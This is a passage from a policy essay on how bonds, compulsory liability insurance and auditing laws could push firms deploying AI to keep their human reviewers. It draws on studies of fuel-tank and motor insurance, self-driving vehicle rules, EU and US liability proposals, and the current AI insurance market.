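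Leaving $200m in cash on deposit would cost the owners $6m a year if it earned three percentage points less there than elsewhere. They would bear this cost whether or not they kept the reviewers, so it would not affect that decision, but it might persuade them to close the business. It is also nearly as much as the reviewers' net benefit to everyone, which is $7m a year.

A much smaller bond could work if the firm forfeited it for dropping the reviewers, even if no disaster followed. The owners gain $2m a year by dropping them, after allowing for the extra risk to their own money. A $5m bond would cancel this gain if the firm had a 40% chance each year of being caught by an inspector and losing the bond. The inspector would need to be able to spot reviewers who approve everything.

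## When compulsory insurance makes firms more careful

Under compulsory liability insurance, a firm may not operate until it has bought a set amount of cover. If it causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims up to that amount. The owners do not have to put up a large sum in advance, as they would with a cash bond, and nobody has to collect money from shareholders afterwards, as under double liability. But insurance also shifts the loss from the firm to the insurer, so whether it makes the firm more careful depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium.

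### A rare loss as a yearly cost

The deployer in the earlier example is worth $100m and could cause $1bn of harm. Suppose the law makes it insure the $900m that it could not pay itself. With reviewers, the annual chance of a failure is 0.1%, so the insurer expects to pay out $0.9m a year. Without them, the chance is 1.1% and the insurer expects to pay out $9.9m. If the premium is risk-rated, meaning that it rises and falls with the firm's own expected losses, dropping the reviewers adds $9m a year to it. It also adds $1m a year to what the owners expect to lose of their own $100m. They would be paying $10m to save $3m, so the reviewers stay. (These figures ignore the insurer's overheads and profit, which customers also pay for in practice.)

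With reviewers, the owners now pay $4m a year in wages, premium and expected losses, compared with $11m without them. These totals are the same as when the harm to outsiders is counted in full, so the owners face the full cost of their decision.

A premium also gives managers who rarely think about disasters a reason to be careful. Trout cites research suggesting that managers neglect very unlikely events, partly because they stay in their jobs for only a few years and investors judge them by quarterly results. A $9m increase in the premium reduces this year's profit even if no failure happens.

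But, as Shavell's argument about voluntary insurance implies, a judgment-proof firm like this one will not buy the policy unless the law requires it. Operating without insurance or reviewers costs its owners $1.1m a year in expected losses, compared with $4m for the cheaper of the two insured options.

Besides setting a price, insurers can inspect a firm before and after they insure it, require certain precautions, and leave the firm to pay the first part of any loss (the deductible). They can also refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke the policy's conditions, but that threat is weak when the accident bankrupts the firm. Its owners have already lost their $100m, so refusing the claim only leaves the victims unpaid. The insurer therefore has to find out before anything fails that the reviewers have gone.

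Insurers can also exclude a type of harm from a policy, or refuse to cover a firm at all. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report from April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It argues that for many American businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. That is probably true of a business whose lenders or customers insist on insurance. A small firm with little to lose may carry on uninsured, but if the law makes insurance compulsory, it has to stop.

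### Moral hazard

A firm has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, which is called moral hazard. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pricing, inspections and conditions improve the firm's conduct by more than moral hazard worsens it.

The table shows how different policies would affect the deployer. It assumes that a fully insured firm keeps its whole value after a failure.

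| Cover | Owners' loss in a failure | Extra expected cost per year without reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100m | $1m |
| $900m above the firm's own $100m, risk-rated | $100m | $10m |
| $900m above the firm's own $100m, flat price | $100m | $1m |
| $1bn from the first dollar, risk-rated | $0 | $10m |
| $1bn from the first dollar, flat price | $0 | $0 |
| $5m above the firm's own $100m, risk-rated | $100m | $1.05m |

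At a flat price, the $900m of cover ensures that victims are paid but gives the owners no new reason to keep the reviewers. Flat-priced cover from the first dollar is worse for safety than no insurance, because owners with nothing at stake would not keep reviewers at any price. Uninsured owners would keep reviewers who cost less than $1m a year. With $5m of cover, even perfect pricing changes very little.

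### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The clearest evidence on pricing comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan with Illinois and Indiana between 1990 and 2003. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring tank owners to carry at least $1m of cover for leaks. Many owners were small businesses, and a bad leak could cost more than a station would ever earn. All three states set up public funds to pay for clean-up and harm to third parties. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank each year, and a fuel tax supplied most of the money.

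By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged basic premiums ranging from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled one, and added 10% to 20% after a leak. Another insurer would not cover a station with unprotected steel tanks from 1975.

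These prices gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. Yin and colleagues calculate that a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while bringing the expense forward would cost it about $2,700. Under a public fund, the station would save nothing in fees.

| Leaks per 100 sites per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
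| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −60.6% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46.2% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49.0% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Over eight years that amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost some $400m to clean up.

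The true effect may be smaller. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal deadline may have prevented more leaks there even without the switch. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was still well below that, but on this basis the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks. The study also compares just one state that switched with two that did not. Yin and colleagues would like it repeated in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

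Owners in Michigan also had a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the fall in reported leaks. An owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and anyone buying a petrol station would normally test the soil first.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. These stations cut the number of tanks they had in use by 16%, while the number at similar stations in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from stations that closed. The proportion that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more. Risk-rated insurance therefore seems to have worked both by getting open stations to reduce their risk and by causing leakier stations to close, although the stations that later closed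 in Michigan were leakier than their counterparts in Illinois before the switch.

The public funds also had safety conditions but rarely enforced them. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that owners and legislators treated payment as an entitlement. Withholding the money would also have left the pollution in the ground. Private insurers could avoid this problem by charging more to insure a dangerous tank before it leaked.

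Tank owners had cover under both systems, so the comparison measures the effect of risk-rated prices, not of insurance itself. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find that fining owners after a leak gives small firms too little incentive, because they can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy, and that insurance can still work.

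### Compulsory motor insurance and road deaths

Motor insurance allows a comparison between people with and without cover, and the results are less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data on American states from 1970 to 1998, when most of them made motor insurance compulsory. Many states also adopted "no-fault" rules, which limit drivers' right to sue one another, so the researchers left those states and years out when they measured the effect of compulsory insurance.

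Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the proportion of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. People may be more likely to buy insurance where the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would not show the effect of insurance on safety. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used only the change in insurance that resulted from the new laws. They estimated that each percentage point reduction in uninsured drivers increased road deaths by about 2%. The version they published in a journal in 2004 also concluded that motor insurance creates moral hazard.

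An effect of 2% is surprisingly large. If 1% of drivers buy insurance and total deaths rise by 2%, the newly insured drivers must be causing extra deaths equal to twice the total caused by an average group of that size. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers are already more dangerous than average, which would make the figure somewhat easier to believe.

The direct effect of the laws on deaths is also unclear. Deaths were slightly lower under compulsory insurance over the whole period and slightly higher in the few years around each law's adoption, but neither difference is statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia explain that newly insured drivers may have become less careful, while those who remained uninsured, now illegally, may have become more careful. When they accounted separately for how states enforced the laws, compulsory insurance was associated with more deaths and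 enforcement with fewer.

Later evidence also suggests moral hazard. *On the Road Again Traffic Fatalities and Auto Insurance Minimums*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, reports higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover. Cohen and Dehejia found that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%. Apparently some drivers take less care when they have less to lose financially, even though a crash could kill them. The owners of a firm that automates are usually far from the accident, so they may have even less reason to be careful once they are insured.

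Even if insurance makes drivers less careful, motor insurers have made cars safer. They fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash and studies improvements such as better headlights. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. That fall had many other causes, and he does not estimate how much insurers contributed.

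### Whether insurers regulate well

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. An insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is and which precautions are worth taking before it can set a price. When it settles a claim, it has to establish the harm and decide who caused it, as a court would. Trout adds that insurers want fewer accidents because they pay for them, and want safer customers because they can then attract more business with lower premiums.

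In the 1910s, American law made employers clearly responsible for their workers' injuries, and insurers began to send inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed in those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement insurers caused.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm but doubt that it often does. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have charged too little to win customers and have failed to cooperate with one another. Some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing accidents. Competition can also discourage an insurer from paying for safety research, because its rivals' customers would benefit too.

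Trout replies that insurance should be judged against how firms behave without it. Insurance can only weaken the incentives of a firm that already takes proper care, but an insurer may improve the conduct of a firm that takes far too little, despite some moral hazard. He therefore begins by asking why firms take too little care and whether an insurer could change that.

| Why firms take too little care | What insurers can do |
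| --- | --- |
| Their owners could not pay for a disaster | Charge for the expected harm every year, if cover is compulsory |
| Managers neglect rare disasters | Make the risk a cost in this year's accounts |
| Safety research also helps competitors | Pay for research that benefits many policyholders |
| One firm's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | Enforce common standards |
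| Customers cannot tell which products are safe | Test and certify products |
| Firms are racing to dominate a market | Refuse to cover firms below a minimum standard |
| Courts expect the same care from firms with different costs | Very little |

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, because market pressure already gives firms some reason to protect their customers.

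Insurers cannot easily correct a race to dominate a market through price alone. A company that would gain billions by reaching the market first may pay the higher premium and hurry anyway. If the company cannot operate uninsured, an insurer can slow it down by refusing to cover it until it meets a minimum standard.

The effect of insurance on firms in financial distress is more disputed. Evans and Gilpatric, whose model showed that struggling firms may neglect safety to stay in business, prefer asset requirements to insurance for such firms. Trout objects that a higher asset requirement would push more firms towards closure. He adds that insurance turns a large, uncertain cost into smaller regular ones and gives the firm an insurer that can insist on precautions. But premiums also burden a firm that is short of cash, and Trout admits the overall effect is unclear.

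### Policyholder, risk, insurer and market

According to Trout, whether insurers reduce harm depends on the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and how the insurance market works. A young company that has never seen a disaster may have a lot to learn from an experienced insurer. But if it is developing a new AI system, it may also know much more about the danger than the insurer does.

Stable risks are easier to price because past claims help predict future ones, but they are less useful when technology changes fast. Very large losses are also hard to price, but insurers may study them more closely. An insurer can absorb many small claims without studying any of them closely, while a single enormous claim could threaten its survival. Trout argues that insurers who knowingly cover such risks have a strong reason to model them, inspect their customers and insist on safeguards, and he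 cites nuclear power as an example.

Some large companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent. Trout thinks a captive is too dependent on its parent to restrain it. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. No single member of a mutual controls the board, and each member helps pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to want them to be careful.

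Competition between insurers can lower prices, but it can also tempt them to ignore risks. A single insurer that covers most of an industry does not have to worry about losing customers to a less demanding rival, and it collects most of the benefit from any safety research it funds. But it could overcharge, especially if the law forces firms to buy from it. A mutual insurer is less likely to overcharge because its customers own it.

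Trout prefers a market in which one specialised insurer covers a few large AI developers, and he would encourage it with a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. Deployers are a harder case because thousands of hospitals, lenders and haulage firms might use automated systems in different ways, and an insurer would have to learn how each of them supervised its own. Trout does not measure how strong any of these effects are, so his framework helps to identify promising cases but cannot show that insurance would work in them.

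### Why cyber insurers did little for security

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data breaches, a risk with several of the features that Trout considers difficult. Schwarcz and Wolff use it as a warning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), where they argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that encourages firms to reduce them. Trout wrote his 2026 article partly as a reply, but he accepts much of their diagnosis.

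Cyber insurers relied for years on long questionnaires that customers filled in once a year. The questionnaires gave them little current information about a customer's security, while hackers kept changing their methods. An insurer that cannot tell a secure company from an insecure one has to base its prices on other things, such as size and industry, so a company gets no discount for being better protected.

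Insurers could also save money without making anyone safer. After some breaches, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a record of its mistakes might help people suing it. This made a large payout less likely, but the company then found it harder to learn how to prevent another breach. Trout thinks only public policy can solve this problem. He recommends disclosure rules and strict liability for catastrophes. Under strict liability, a firm would have to pay even if it had been careful, so it would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

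Cyber insurers have recently improved, according to Trout. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies, and they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. This weakens the case for expecting AI insurers to repeat every early mistake that cyber insurers made, though Trout doesn't estimate how many breaches the changes have prevented.

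He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that size and industry predict total losses fairly well. But an insurer can predict losses accurately without reducing them. Trout answers that even crude premiums rise as a company expands a risky activity, which discourages it from expanding too far. This may be true, but it would not persuade the deployer to keep the reviewers. Dropping them changes neither its size nor its industry, so a premium based on those facts would leave the extra cost of dropping them at $1m a year.

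To do better, an insurer would have to check the reviewers' work. Trout suggests testing AI systems by trying to make them fail, which is much cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear plant. That wouldn't necessarily test the people watching the system. An insurer with access to the firm's records could see how long each approval took. It could also insert some faulty decisions and count how many the reviewers stopped.

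These checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose the insurer noticed that the reviewers were gone in only one year out of four, and charged the extra $9m only in those years. The owners would pay an average of $2.25m a year in extra premiums and expect to lose another $1m a year of their own money. That total of $3.25m is slightly more than the $3m they would save by dropping the reviewers.

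## Rules and proposals for autonomous systems

An insurer can charge a firm more for dropping its reviewers only if the firm buys insurance. Most laws that require firms to insure autonomous systems concern vehicles, because drivers had to carry insurance long before cars could drive themselves.

### Self-driving vehicles

To test or deploy self-driving vehicles on California's public roads, a manufacturer must show that it could pay $5m in damages for injuries, deaths and property damage. It can use insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself. The amount doesn't depend on the number of cars. A manufacturer that insures itself pays no premium, and nobody outside the company sets a price based on how well people supervise its cars.

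Britain adapted ordinary motor insurance instead. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, victims can claim compensation from the insurer without proving that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible, but it has to establish its own case against them. This differs from CSIS's description of British law as imposing strict liability on manufacturers of self-driving cars.

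The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving model to have a company that answers to the government for its safety and has sound finances. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a vehicle's keeper, usually the firm that runs it, to arrange for a human "technical supervisor" and to buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor. When the vehicle reaches the limits of what it can handle, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also switch the system off remotely.

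| | California | Britain | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs cover | The manufacturer | Whoever uses the vehicle or lets others use it | The vehicle's keeper |
| Amount | $5m in total | Unlimited for injury and death, at least £1.2m for property | The keeper's strict liability stops at €10m for injury and death and €2m for property |
| Human oversight | A link to a remote operator in driverless tests | A licensed operator if nobody in the vehicle can take over | A technical supervisor |
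| Must the price reflect oversight? | No | No | No |

British and German insurers may charge an operator more if it supervises its vehicles badly, but no law requires them to, and they can do so only if they can observe the supervision. The German rule depends less on premiums because it does not let a firm save money by having no supervisor. A firm could still assign too many vehicles to one supervisor, and an insurer that has to pay for the accidents has a reason to check for this.

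### AI in general

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a similar rule for AI outside vehicles. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for the harm their systems caused and would have had to insure against it. Operators included both the firms that used a system and those that kept it running in the background, so the rule would have covered the firm that decides about reviewers.

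However, the Parliament proposed a maximum of only €2m for injury and death and €1m for damage to property and certain financial losses, shared among all the victims of a failure. If dropping the reviewers added one percentage point to the annual chance of a failure, even an insurer that priced the risk perfectly would raise the premium by at most €30,000 a year, far less than the reviewers' wages.

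The resolution was only a request to the European Commission, which proposed something weaker in September 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss, but they would still have had to show that someone was at fault. The proposal did not require insurance and left that question to a review several years later. According to CSIS, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive and formally withdrew it that July.

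The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Even a careful manufacturer has to compensate people injured by its defective products. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who expects little change because the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective.

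The directive does not require anyone to buy insurance. It also does little about a deployer that drops its reviewers, because it makes the software's manufacturer liable but generally not a hospital that uses the software, unless the hospital has substantially modified it. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so people whose insurance claims were wrongly rejected by a system could not use it to recover their money.

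The EU's AI Act will require firms that deploy high-risk systems to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee them. CSIS reports that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

In the United States, liability for AI still depends mainly on general law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable. The law professor Anat Lior thinks that AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that firms that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute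 to the harm.

Gaps in liability also weaken compulsory insurance, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance no longer tracks the risk if companies are not held liable for the harm they cause. If a court would not consider it careless to drop the reviewers, an insurer has no reason to charge a company more for doing so.

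### Auditors or insurers as inspectors

Several American laws and bills rely on outside auditors instead of insurance. The state licenses or approves private "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which check whether AI systems meet safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of licensed private regulators, and a nonprofit called Fathom turned a version of it into model legislation. Supporters of this approach think private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update technical standards faster.

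*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects that developers would usually choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that audit them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped around for the rating agency that would grade them highest. An IVO that wants repeat business would also have a reason to be lenient. A government could withdraw the licences of lenient IVOs, but to recognise them it would need much of the expertise it was trying to avoid building.

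Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurers do the checking. An insurer could employ the same experts as an IVO, or hire an independent firm, but it would lose money if their assessment was wrong. He gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an electrical product tester that fire insurers helped found in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but buyers want strict tests because they are usually the people the product might hurt. AI systems can harm people who never bought or used them, and customers have less reason to insist on strict tests to protect those people.

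Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would base their prices on a developer's computing power, its safety test results and how widely it deploys its models. They would have to reassess the risk for each major new training run and each decision to release a model for anyone to download. The developer would still pay part of each loss, which would limit moral hazard.

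Weil says that neither of the government's tasks requires expert judgment about which models are safe. The government may not need to judge individual models, but it would still need some idea of how much harm is possible to set the minimum. Weil does not propose an amount.

Weil also concedes that insurers would have little reason to price a catastrophe too large for them to pay for. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

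CSIS, whose paper Fathom funded, replies that IVOs would be better supervised than the rating agencies were. Connecticut's law and a bill in Ohio bar an IVO's staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. This removes some conflicts of interest, but an IVO still wants to keep its client. Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers also compete for clients, and that some have charged too little to win them. But an insurer that is too lenient, unlike an IVO, eventually has to pay the claims. CSIS adds that an insurer could use an IVO's findings while keeping its own money at risk, so lawmakers could combine the two approaches.

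### The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI developers hire IVOs, publish plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. It would not make them buy insurance, although Weil thinks Congress could amend it to do so. Firms that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

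The bill's sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. In mid-September it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Democrats won control of the House in November, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to chair the committee from January. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that it was still unclear what Congress's future work on AI would look like.

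The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's definition of catastrophic risk included an AI model taking harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". Developers would have had to plan for that danger, but this duty would not have required their customers to employ reviewers. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how companies use AI, so states could probably still have required deployers to carry insurance.

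California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office). Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, which was true of the version Weil described. That version would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no such protection. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. No firm has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An IVO may take payment from the company it checks as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's findings can hire a different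 auditor the next. A companion law, which CIO Dive reports the governor signed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Connecticut's pilot programme, which starts in July 2027, may do more about human oversight because its IVOs will check particular deployments of AI. A firm that passes will be able to use the result as evidence in court. But the programme is voluntary, so a firm that has dismissed its reviewers need not take part.

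### A large policy for a few developers

Trout doubts that every form of compulsory insurance would improve safety, and contrasts a bad design with a better one. The bad design would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100m of cover for a wide range of harms. It would allow insurers to exclude catastrophes and let firms buy the cover from insurers they own.

He expects such a requirement to attract many insurers. Many would underprice their policies to win customers and gather data, then wait to see what claims came in. Because their customers would be spread across many industries, they would have little reason to study any one industry closely. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captive insurers, so no outsider would check their work.

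| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Amount | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
| Which insurers | Any, including captives | Financially strong ones, and no captives that insure only their owner |

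Trout prefers the narrow requirement. It would cover named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological or chemical weapons. Because one claim could cost billions, the insurer would have to act before a loss occurred.

Finding an insurer would be difficult. Trout estimates from conversations with the industry that a few large insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, or $18m to $30m for a $300m policy. Insurance against ordinary technology errors typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the limit. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer cover much above $500m.

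Trout would therefore encourage AI developers to form a mutual. A mutual returns its surplus to members, so its premiums would be lower, and developers could lend it their engineers. If developers refused, the government could make existing insurers form a joint pool, which would charge more. He considers either option better than leaving the risk uninsured, but he does not want a lack of cover to halt AI development.

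Trout also considers two political objections. Insurers might lobby against stronger liability laws because those laws would increase their claims. He cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced major American liability reforms. Governments might also neglect their own expertise if insurers seemed to be managing the problem. Trout accepts this danger but points out that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags.

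Trout's narrow requirement would not apply to the typical deployer. A hospital that dropped its reviewers would not have to buy cover, and an insurer would find out only if it asked the developer how its customers used the model. The broad requirement would include the hospital, but $100m of cover is too little to deter the deployer in the earlier example from dropping its reviewers. Even if the cover were accurately priced, dropping them would add $1m a year to the deployer's premium and $1m to its owners' expected losses, which together are less than the $3m the owners would save.

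### Strict liability without insurance

On 24 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states in Tsalidis (2026), *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, which is one way to fill the liability gap that Weil and Arnold describe. Its full text, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

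A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own or in an unexpected way. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. A parent company would also be liable if it managed the model's development day to day, so it could not avoid liability by putting the work in a subsidiary.

The ARCH bill does not require insurance, a bond or a minimum level of assets. It also exempts passive investors, so shareholders would lose only their shares. A start-up could therefore still have too few assets to pay the damages it owes.

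Deployers outside the developer's own group would also owe nothing under the bill, although victims could still sue them under other laws. If a deployer dropped its reviewers and a failure then caused $1.2bn of damage to outsiders' property, the developer would owe the full amount. The bill would void any contract clause requiring the deployer to reimburse the developer, but the developer could still refuse to supply firms that had no reviewers, or charge them more.

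The ban on such clauses responds to the terms on which AI companies sell their models. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms. Developers promise to cover some copyright claims, but not injuries, discrimination or fraud. Deployers therefore currently bear much of the risk, and the ARCH bill would move the largest losses back to the developer.

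### Proposals to limit liability

Other bills would reduce AI companies' liability. Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers of the largest models from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ohio House Bill 628 would create a presumption that a company is not liable for a type of harm if an IVO has verified its system against that harm. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted wrongly on purpose, misled the IVO or concealed a serious risk. CSIS reports that the Ohio bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

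Protection of this kind might reward a firm for keeping its reviewers if an IVO required them, but the reward is weak for a firm that could never pay for a disaster. Suppose the deployer in the earlier example would be fully protected if it kept its reviewers and fully liable if it dropped them. Its owners would still rather bear an expected loss of $1.1m a year than spend $3m on reviewers. If a failure happened despite the reviewers, the victims would receive nothing, whereas under ordinary liability they could at least claim the firm's $100m.

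Weil and Arnold argue that a legal shield encourages a company to do only what earns the shield, even if it knows of a better precaution. They would let companies present an audit in court as evidence of care, but the audit would not decide the case. California and Connecticut chose roughly this approach.

None of these American bills would require AI deployers in general to post a bond. California's $5m rule for self-driving vehicles comes closest, but a surety bond is only one of three ways to satisfy it.

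### What insurers offer now

Most firms that use AI have some cover for it by default, because their general business policies predate the technology and do not mention it. Insurers are now moving to exclude AI. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In July it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. CSIS counts more than 60 groups of insurers that have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because of an accusation.

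An insurer that applies for the exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained the option but has said it has no current plans to use it. CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. About 80% of the combinations are excluded. This figure overstates the gap, because a firm needs only one policy that covers a given risk, and some policies are not meant to cover certain risks, as with employment insurance and patent theft. For now, general and product liability policies can still cover injuries and physical damage, which matter most to accident victims.

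Insurers have reason to be wary because a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also often know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, they reported that they collected little data on this and did not always know whether a customer used AI at all. An insurer without this information could not tell which firms had reviewers.

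A few specialists do sell AI cover:

- Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees a target, such as an error rate, with the customer and pays if the system does worse.
- Armilla offers up to $25m for failures that include false outputs and breaches of regulations.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50m. Its customers have to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every three months.
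- Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer AI cover to customers of Google Cloud, as Sellers reports in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

Frequent tests could give an insurer enough information to charge more when reviewers are missing, as long as the tests cover the people as well as the software. But coverage limits are low. With $50m of accurately priced cover, dropping the reviewers would cost the owners of the deployer discussed earlier $1.5m a year, half of what they would save. The developers' own cover is small too. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m for emerging AI risks, and says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. A captive lets a company set money aside for its own losses, but does not increase the amount that outside insurers will risk.

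CSIS warns that insurers' retreat will slow AI adoption. It contrasts this with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for priority technologies, including AI. Its evidence is mostly about demand. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, but that doesn't show how many would stop using AI without it. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the concern is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market is likely to develop, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and wants a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can learn faster.

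The warning would become more serious if cover were compulsory. Weil thinks the system is working properly when an expensive premium makes a company slow down. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse everyone because they cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, the firm that kept its reviewers has to stop too.

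## Losses too large for any firm or insurer

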